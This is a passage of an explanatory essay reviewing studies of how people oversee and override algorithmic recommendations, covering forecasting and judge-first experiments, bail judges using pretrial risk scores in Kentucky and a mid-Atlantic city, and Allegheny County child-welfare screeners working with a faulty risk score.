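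Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that their monitors had the same information as the model, and that real monitors may have less because a model can use more inputs than a person can take in. That is true of some jobs, but in others the person knows more, like the doctor who had heard that the patient's daughter was leaving. In a summary for an Oxford University law blog, they write that the trade-off probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the monitor is, and whether the monitor can see and process the inputs. Their experiment is good evidence against relying on a reviewer who sees only what the model sees and never learns how the cases turned out, but it doesn't show how a better-informed reviewer would perform.

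The study deliberately gave no feedback, since in many real applications nobody knows straight away whether a prediction was right. But this also kept participants from learning where the model was weak. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring a "habituation effect", the difference between people who have had the algorithm's help on every earlier decision and people who are getting it for the first time. Twenty forecasts in one sitting cannot show whether a monitor who has worked with a model for a year is more likely to know its weaknesses or to have stopped looking for them.

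### When higher uptake makes up for worse forecasts

An invented example shows why adjustment can lower accuracy in one experiment and raise it in another. A chain of shops has a model whose daily sales forecasts miss by 10 crates on average, while managers who forecast alone miss by 14. Half of the managers use the model if they cannot change its forecasts. Three-quarters use it if they can, but their changes add half a crate to its average error.

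| Invented case | Average error, fixed forecasts | Average error, adjustable forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who reject the model forecast alone | 0.50 × 10 + 0.50 × 14 = 12.0 | 0.75 × 10.5 + 0.25 × 14 = 11.4 |
| Managers who reject the model get an equally accurate colleague's forecast, and adjust it just as badly | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| The chain makes everyone use the model | 10.0 | 10.5 |

Let *a* be the model's error, *h* the error of whatever people use instead, and *d* the error that adjusting adds to the model. If uptake rises from *u*₀ to *u*₁ and the alternative stays as it was, allowing adjustment reduces the average error when

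*u*₁*d* < (*u*₁ − *u*₀)(*h* − *a*).

The left side is the harm done by everyone who now adjusts the model, and the right side is the gain from the people who have switched to it. In the first case, adjusting could add as much as 1.3 crates of error before the chain lost its gain. In the second, *h* equals *a*, so there is nothing to gain from switching. The original experiments match the first case. Sele and Chugunova's experiment matches the second, and they note that lower uptake of the algorithm did not affect the quality of their participants' decisions.

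Their figures also show that the benefit of allowing adjustment depends on how much it raises uptake. Suppose the harm is 0.6 percentiles and uptake rises from 66% to 73%. Adjustment then improves overall accuracy only if whatever people use instead of the model is at least 6.3 percentiles less accurate. In Dietvorst and colleagues' two-round study, that was the gap between people who forecast alone and people who used the fixed model, so the gain from higher uptake would have roughly offset the harm. With the much larger rise in that study's companion experiment, from 47% to about 70%, a gap of about 2 percentiles would be enough. Before it allows adjustments, an organisation therefore needs to find out what its staff do when they refuse the model.

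### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Participants who could adjust the recommendation saw it before they had formed their own view. People can anchor on a figure they see first, starting from it and adjusting too little. Having them record their own judgement first might help. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Their participants, unlike those in the forecasting task, had the evidence they needed to see that the machine was wrong.

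In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain rated the probability of guilt in three criminal cases as high, medium or low. For each case, they read seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence and saw a rating of high or low from a fictitious AI system. The AI's rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it before giving their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it.

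In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the machine's wrong answer. But after the people who judged first saw that answer and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% of them were right. At the same step, 34.2% of the other group were right, and the difference was not significant.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the machine's wrong assessment, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", so the most common response to a clear contradiction was to compromise. Counting only how often people accepted the machine's answer would have missed most of its influence. Experts seem to compromise as well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, experts' final estimates lay about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's, and they shifted towards the AI's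 figure whether this helped or harmed.

Agudo and colleagues' second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases. It removed the ambiguous statements and had people give their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. In the three cases where the machine was wrong, people who judged before seeing its answer again gave better initial answers. When the statements pointed to innocence, they put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 among those who saw the machine's answer first. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The advantage again disappeared when people confirmed or modified the assessment. Of those who judged first, 31.3% got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. In the first experiment, seeing a correct assessment first had improved people's own judgements, but the second did not replicate this.

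Judging first protected people's initial answers but did little to protect the answers they gave once they could see the machine's assessment. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement.

The experiment's screens were modelled on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, far less often than participants disagreed with the fictitious system. But the errors in the experiment were unusually obvious, and officials who change a RisCanvi rating need another person to validate the change. They may therefore accept its ratings as much to avoid the extra effort as because they trust the system.

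### Newer experiments on the order of judgement

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that judging before seeing the AI's advice had a benefit that did last until the final answer. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, with four options for each. Half of the AI recommendations contained a deliberate error. With misleading advice, 53.5% of the final answers from trainees who judged first matched the experts' plan and reason, compared with 37.3% from those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the two groups did not differ significantly (65.2% and 66.2%).

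The answer format may explain why Yan's result differs from Agudo and colleagues'. The trainee teachers had to pick one plan, so they could not settle on a middle answer such as "medium". Yan did not publicly preregister the analysis, but the result held when the analysis included the participants Yan had excluded for inattention or haste.

Half of the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading, far more than most organisations would tolerate. Judging first gained 16.2 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost 1.0 when it was right. Taken at face value, these figures mean the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were wrong in about 6% of cases. That estimate is unreliable because the loss of 1.0 could easily be chance, but judging first clearly helps less as the AI improves.

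Participants in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and the AI that advised them was wrong in 7.5% of cases. In one of three preregistered experiments, 86 people did this task without advice, with the AI's answer on screen from the start, or by deciding first and seeing the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. When the AI was wrong, people who decided first did worse overall, because in about a quarter of those cases they had made the same mistake as the AI and so received no warning.

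A trial with 70 doctors also found no overall advantage in judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave the doctors a customised version of the language model GPT-4 for diagnosing written cases. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points between the two orders. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points.

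When doctors went first, they also influenced the AI, which made its analysis less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had.

### Giving the disagreement to someone else

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an arrangement close to the one that Agudo and colleagues recommend. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The test used more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 existing datasets in areas such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The arrangement was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all 10, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

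The difference comes from how people handle disagreement. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong, and in about 13 the reverse was true. People who received the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right, so they got 17 or 18 of the 34 disputed cases right. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong, and so got about 21 right.

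People may keep their own answers partly out of concern for appearances. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered first and could revise if the AI disagreed. A treatment designed to test the effect of this concern made them follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew its advice was 85% accurate, but the answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time.

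Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-break arrangement by combining decisions that people had made alone, so the second person never knew there was a dispute to settle. A real tie-breaker who knew which answer was the machine's might behave more like someone receiving advice. The arrangement would also need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Under the tie-break arrangement, the person who first judged the case can no longer override the AI and can only send the case to a colleague. It also protects poorly against the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

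## Bail judges who can depart from a risk score

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, American judges who use risk scores to decide on bail don't know the right answers, and their mistakes can put people in jail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides how a defendant, who is still legally innocent, will wait for trial. The judge can release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail (a sum he must post before he can leave jail), or detain him outright. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports that these hearings most often last about five minutes.

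A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Researchers call either outcome misconduct.

### From twelve questions to a recommendation

Kentucky's score was simple enough to work out by hand. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives the points table the state used from March 2011 to June 2013. Kentucky's pretrial agency had fitted a statistical model to its own court records and turned the result into twelve yes-or-no questions. An officer interviewed the defendant, checked his record and added up the points.

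| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than twelve months in the area | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour charge | 2 |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
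| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Suppose a defendant has a job but moved to the county last spring, and has an open case and one misdemeanour conviction. He gets 2 points for the recent move, 7 for the open case and 2 for the conviction. His total of 11 is moderate. If he also had a felony conviction and had once missed court on a misdemeanour charge, he would score 14, which is high.

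The officer then phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and gave the risk level but not the points. A judge who heard "moderate" could not tell whether the score was 6 or 13, or know that most of the points came from the open case. If the judge then set money bail because of the open case, that case would count against the defendant twice.

Until June 2011, judges received the risk level without a recommendation. A new state law then recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

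The legislature set the cut-off for the recommendation because it wanted more people released, and it could have used the same predictions to recommend the opposite. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14.

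Pretrial risk scores distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants only moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who would commit misconduct and one who would not, the tools gave the first a higher score roughly 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a well-informed judge would have many errors to correct.

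### Judging overrides when some outcomes are missing

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges correct a risk tool's recommendations. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining the 16% of defendants who scored 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, with or without check-ins.

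Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that also described the charges, where the defendant lived, and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers had a clear standard for accuracy.

But researchers can observe misconduct only among defendants whom a judge releases. If the tool recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

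Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing judges with one another. The court assigned judges to cases by rotating shifts, so the judge a defendant got within a shift was close to random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges released many people whom the strict ones would have jailed.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose a strict judge releases 80% of the defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 95%, and 13.5% of those released commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by half a percentage point for every 5 percentage points more released, so if a judge released everyone below the cut-off, the rate should be about 14%. This is also the estimate for an algorithm that releases all of them. The researchers made such estimates by drawing a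 line through the results of all 62 judges at each of a series of cut-offs.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share.

A judge who is stricter than the tool's designers but ranks defendants as the tool does gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge picked the wrong people to release. The comparison therefore measures how well a judge tells defendants apart, not how many a court should release.

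The difference averaged 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average misconduct rate among released defendants. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The margin of error is about 12 points either way for the 90% estimate but about 28 points for the 69% estimate, so fewer than half of the judges may have done worse than random release.

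The remaining 10% of judges were more accurate than the algorithm, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The researchers measured fairness by comparing the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm.

The city's judges released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would have lowered the rate to 14.7%. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to about 147. The additional 15 would have come from the 170 detained defendants, a rate of 9%, so the judges seem to have detained people who were safer than those they released. But if the true rate with everyone released were two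 percentage points higher than the estimate, the detained group would have been the riskier one.

Even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. This weighting tested whether the judges were pursuing a different goal, such as preventing serious crimes rather than missed court dates. The share of judges who did worse was at least 74% in every group of defendants examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main results in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

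### What the better judges did differently

The researchers split the judges into two groups. The better group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it was broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm. This group raised accuracy, with 1.5 percentage points less misconduct than the algorithm, while the other judges had 3.5 points more.

Both groups overrode about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so the number of overrides doesn't show whether they help. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that was the only significant result among several characteristics tested on 62 people, so it could easily be due to chance.

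The groups differed more in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although both facts were only weakly related to risk. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom the pretrial officer had flagged as a threat, even though those facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

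The weaker judges also reacted more strongly after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant, already on pretrial release, was accused of a homicide or another very serious violent crime. Over their next four shifts, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The drop faded within a few shifts, and the smaller group of people released did not commit noticeably less misconduct.

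Angelova and colleagues rightly call this evidence suggestive. They modelled the judges' decisions using everything they had coded from the files, but the model explained only 1 point of the weaker judges' 3.5-point shortfall and almost none of the better judges' advantage. Yet the judges had mostly based their decisions on those same files. The better judges may have been using details or combinations of facts that the researchers did not code.

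The stronger judges also set money bail less often than the weaker judges, by 10 percentage points. They ordered supervision more often, by 13 points, and drug or alcohol conditions more often, by 9. If supervision or treatment helps people stay out of trouble, these judges could have had lower misconduct rates without being any better at judging who was dangerous.

### Why a recommendation changes decisions

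Judges in the mid-Atlantic city responded to the tool. Release rates fell by 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detain. But a higher score also signals higher risk, so this drop does not show how much the recommendation itself mattered.

Kentucky offers a way to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score. Judges there could already hear the risk level before June 2011, when a new law recommended against money bail in low-risk and moderate-risk cases but left the scoring unchanged. After the law took effect, releases without money bail in those cases rose from 31% to about 47%. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

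Some of this rise could have come from judges paying attention to risk levels for the first time, since the law also required them to consider the levels. To account for this, Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. After allowing for judges who had not been using the levels, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This is a relative increase of 30 to 40%, since 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail.

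A simpler check supports the finding. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points on the risk score, so any judge could see that they were low risk without hearing it from an officer. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that following a recommendation makes a mistake less costly to the judge. When a defendant commits a crime on release, everyone can see who released him. When a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, there is nothing to see. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

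*D* × (chance that he stays in jail if bail is set) < *B* × (chance of misconduct if released without it),

where *D* is what it costs the judge to have someone detained and *B* is the blame for a release that goes wrong. These are costs to the judge's own reputation, so the resulting threshold can differ from the break-even rule for society as a whole.

Suppose a judge weighs the blame five times as heavily as detaining someone, and half of the people given money bail cannot pay. The judge sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation from the legislature halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. Some defendants who would have had to pay are now released without paying, even though the judge's opinion of them hasn't changed.

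The evidence fits this account but does not establish it. Albright has no direct measure of how exposed to blame judges felt, only anecdotes, such as New York judges telling courtrooms that the law had forced them to release someone. Kentucky's judges might also have complied because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because giving a reason for departing took slightly more effort. These explanations lead to different advice. If judges comply because they fear blame, they could find it hard to resist a recommendation to detain even when it is wrong.

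### Effects across whole court systems

A risk score can change judges' decisions without making them more accurate. Imai and colleagues (2023) ran the first randomised trial of giving judges a risk score in a working court. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that Kentucky and many other places have adopted, for some defendants but not others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who summarise the trial, report that judges followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time when they received it. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly with and without the score.

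The 70% figure is weak evidence of the tool's influence, since judges would often have agreed with it anyway. The result on accuracy is more informative, although the trial had only 1,891 cases. If the two groups were of equal size and about 30% of defendants had a bad outcome, the trial could easily have missed a difference of up to about four percentage points. The gap between judges and the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study was smaller than that, at 2.4 points.

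In a later analysis of the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. Unlike Angelova and colleagues, they found that the tool made more mistakes than the judges. In particular, it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. Whether judges do worse than an algorithm therefore depends on which algorithm is used and where its designers set the cut-offs.

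Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence weakened over time. Judges were more lenient than the tool advised toward offenders with certain ages, marital statuses and employment records, and gave longer sentences to Black offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that always following the advice would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending.

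That estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, there would be more reoffending than estimated. This is the same problem of missing outcomes, and here the researchers had no way around it.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) also found that tools in two states had little or no effect on how many people went to prison, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review is not systematic, and nearly all of the good studies come from the United States.

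"Modest" may also understate some of the results. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools lowered the odds of incarceration by 37%. In a court that jails 40% of defendants, that would reduce the share to about 30%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect. Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation backed by law can change decisions substantially, at least for a while. Esthappan cites an earlier evaluation by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrative support for it declined.

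### Why judges ignore scores, or cite them when it suits

Judges' use of risk scores varies widely between courts. New York City's tool predicts only whether people will return to court. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) found that the tool recommended unconditional release in 79% of violent felony cases between 2021 and 2023, while judges granted it in 25%. The gap was much smaller for misdemeanours, where the tool recommended it in 92% of cases and judges granted it in 78%. A judge worried about violence may accept the tool's prediction but still reject its recommendation, because the tool doesn't predict violence.

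Pennsylvania's sentencing tool has had even less influence. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that judges there overwhelmingly ignored its recommendations, and that distrust of algorithms did not explain why. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. Pruss attributes the neglect to three features of how the courts were organised, including different county norms for pre-sentence investigations. Letting judges adjust the score, which raised uptake among the forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, would do little about those features.

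Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges had many cases and little time, had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and faced scrutiny whenever a release went wrong. Esthappan found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify harsher measures that eased these pressures. A high score gave them an official reason for a decision that was already safer for them.

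This fits Albright's account of blame, but it is less encouraging than the Kentucky results. There, the law backed leniency, and judges became more lenient. When judges can choose whether to mention a score, they can use it to defend strict decisions and leave it out when it favours the defendant. The interviews show how judges explain their decisions, but not how often the scores changed them. Judges who agree to talk to a sociologist may also differ from those who refuse.

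Other studies that Esthappan reviews describe less visible forms of control. In one southern county, judges saw the scores as a way of supervising them and effectively ignored the scores. Elsewhere, court officers adjusted the answers they entered until the score matched their own opinion of the defendant. An audit of overrides would miss these cases because the records would show that the judge followed the tool.

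### Restricting overrides, and the case for judicial independence

Much of the case for restricting overrides rests on comparisons between judges who follow a tool closely and judges who don't. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The second group released more than three times as many defendants as the first. Recidivism did not differ between the two groups' defendants, and racial gaps in detention shrank as adherence rose.

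The RAND study compares all the defendants assigned to each group of judges, including those the judges detained. So if the caseloads were alike, missing outcomes are less of a problem than in a study of released defendants alone. The study is weaker evidence about the tool, because a judge who releases nearly everyone will agree with most recommendations to release, even without reading them. The results suggest that strict judges could release many more people without endangering the public, but they do not show that the score helps judges decide whom to release.

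Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the city had released the same number of people but chosen them by risk score, it would have had about 300 fewer incidents of misconduct a year, a saving they value at $2.8 million.

Anwar and colleagues note that jurisdictions generally cannot require judges to follow a tool. Judicial independence means that a judge decides each case on the law and the facts, free from pressure by the government or the public. A binding score would weaken that independence. The Kentucky cut-off shows that a recommendation includes a decision about how many people should wait in jail, and whoever set a binding cut-off would make that decision for every judge in the state.

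If judges had to follow the score, they would also have to follow its flaws. The tools are trained on arrest data, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol, so two people who behave identically can get different scores. A judge who knows this can allow for it. Some defendants will also always have something in their favour that the form does not ask about, like the discharged patient's daughter in the hospital example.

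These arguments are strongest where judges use their independence on the defendant's behalf. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided before hearing from the defendant, rarely asked questions, and became harsher after an unrelated crime. They were free to depart from the tool, but the news still influenced them. If Albright is right about blame, a recommendation to release may even help judges resist public pressure, because they can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong.

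The effect of limiting overrides also depends on which ones a rule prevents. In that city, judges detained about 10 in every 100 defendants against the tool's advice and released about 9 in every 100 against it. Forcing judges to follow every recommendation would have reversed both sets of decisions. A court could instead make only recommendations to release binding, or hard to depart from, and still let judges release defendants whom the tool recommends detaining. Judges could then still protect defendants from wrongful detention, which is what defendants most need an independent judge for. This rule would not stop judges from releasing defendants unwisely, so its effect on public safety would depend on how well the tool identifies people who are safe to release.

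### Discretion only for judges whose overrides help

If a tenth of judges improve on the algorithm and the rest do worse, an obvious policy is to let only that tenth override it. Judges' skill does seem to persist. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose early record predicted one more percentage point of misconduct had a later rate about 0.7 points higher. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for chance.

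But the study also reports that its estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge performs. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases over nearly three and a half years and released about 510 of the defendants. With a misconduct rate near 16%, a rough calculation shows that chance alone could move that judge's rate by about 3 percentage points either way. The typical shortfall against the algorithm was 2.4 points, so an average judge's record could not reliably show whether the judge was better or worse. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take more than 30 years at the same pace.

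Good judges are also rare, so many of the judges a test picked out would be the wrong ones. Of 62 judges, 6 are better than the algorithm. A test that classified judges correctly 80% of the time, which is probably more accurate than these records would allow, would find about 5 of them. It would also pass about 11 of the other 56. About two-thirds of the 16 judges free to override would then be making decisions worse. The court would still do better than if all 62 were free to override, but it would have trouble defending the result to a judge who had lost the power, or to a defendant whose judge had wrongly kept it.

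Any such scheme would have to compare judges at the same release rate, because a judge could otherwise reduce misconduct by released defendants just by detaining more people. Defendants with identical cases would also come before judges with different powers, although large differences between judges already lead to similar unequal treatment.

Judges who must follow a risk score could build up a more useful record of their disagreements with it than judges who can depart from it. Suppose a judge must follow a recommendation to release a defendant but writes down "I would have detained him". The defendant goes home, and the court eventually learns whether the judge was right. If the judge had been able to detain him, nobody would have found out. This doesn't work for recommendations to detain, because the defendant stays in jail and the court can't observe what he would have done if released.

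Angelova and colleagues also suggest changes that don't require anyone to rank judges. The algorithm's designers could include the facts that skilled judges seem to use. Courts could regularly tell judges what happened to the people they released, and teach them to ignore race and to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. The researchers tested none of these changes, and the facts they could identify explained very little of what the best judges were doing.

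## Child-welfare screeners working with faulty risk scores

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better choices by following the risk score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-welfare staff some wrong scores for a time, and in many of those cases they did not follow the score.

The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges legally defined abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. The county can dismiss the other reports, which make up about four-fifths of the total and mostly allege neglect. A needless investigation can be traumatic for a family, while a wrong dismissal can leave a child in danger.

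### What the score predicts and who can overrule it

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores these reports from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which ran until November 2018 and contained two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Both used county records such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public assistance, but not the caller's account of what had happened.

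Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the report received from either model. In an example from the county's methodology paper, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the older of two children scores 12 for foster care and 15 for a new report, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15.

The screener assessed the report and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reviewed the recommendation and the score and made the final decision. If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. Staff could still dismiss the report, but only with a supervisor's approval. Since supervisors already made the final decision on every report, this requirement was probably a lower barrier than the word "mandatory" suggests. Staff didn't need special approval to investigate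 a family with a low score.

The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that staff now see a label instead of a number for reports at either end of the scale. A report gets a high-risk label if it scores 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, and the software selects "investigate" by default. A report gets a low-risk label if it scores 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, and the software selects "dismiss" by default. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

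### A fault that displayed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, it emerged that the tool's live database queries were returning zeros for some of its inputs, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. A deliberate experiment would have been unethical because it would have misled staff about children who might be in danger.

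The researchers recalculated each score from corrected records and compared it with the score staff had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that staff had to investigate.

Staff responded to the tool by investigating different reports. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45% after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has the resources for. Among reports that a working tool would have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

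Staff responded much less to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

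Staff had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. When scores were below the top of the scale, staff treated overestimated reports much like correctly scored ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could still open the county's records, which had the correct facts where the tool had zeros. Staff had also heard the caller's account and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The tool showed them a score but none of its inputs. The researchers suggest that displaying the inputs might have helped staff find the fault, or might have discouraged them from checking the original records.

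### What the faulty scores can and cannot prove

In this study, a displayed score was wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. The study therefore tested whether staff could compensate for bad data, not whether they could improve on the model when it was working properly, which is what the bail researchers measured.

Screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing any errors. A screener who read the records and paid little attention to the score would investigate more of the families with troubling histories, whose recalculated scores were high. The study is therefore strong evidence against automation bias but weaker evidence that staff could tell a bad score from a good one.

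The figures for mandatory labels also don't establish whether most overrides were corrections. Staff dismissed 340 of the 1,000 reports with these labels, including 43% of those labelled wrongly. Wrongly labelled reports could therefore make up more than half of the dismissals only if there were at least 395 of them. There were probably fewer, because most displayed scores were close to the recalculated ones. If so, most overrides of the mandatory label rejected a label that a working tool would also have applied. Some of those overrides may have been good decisions, but the study can't show whether they were.

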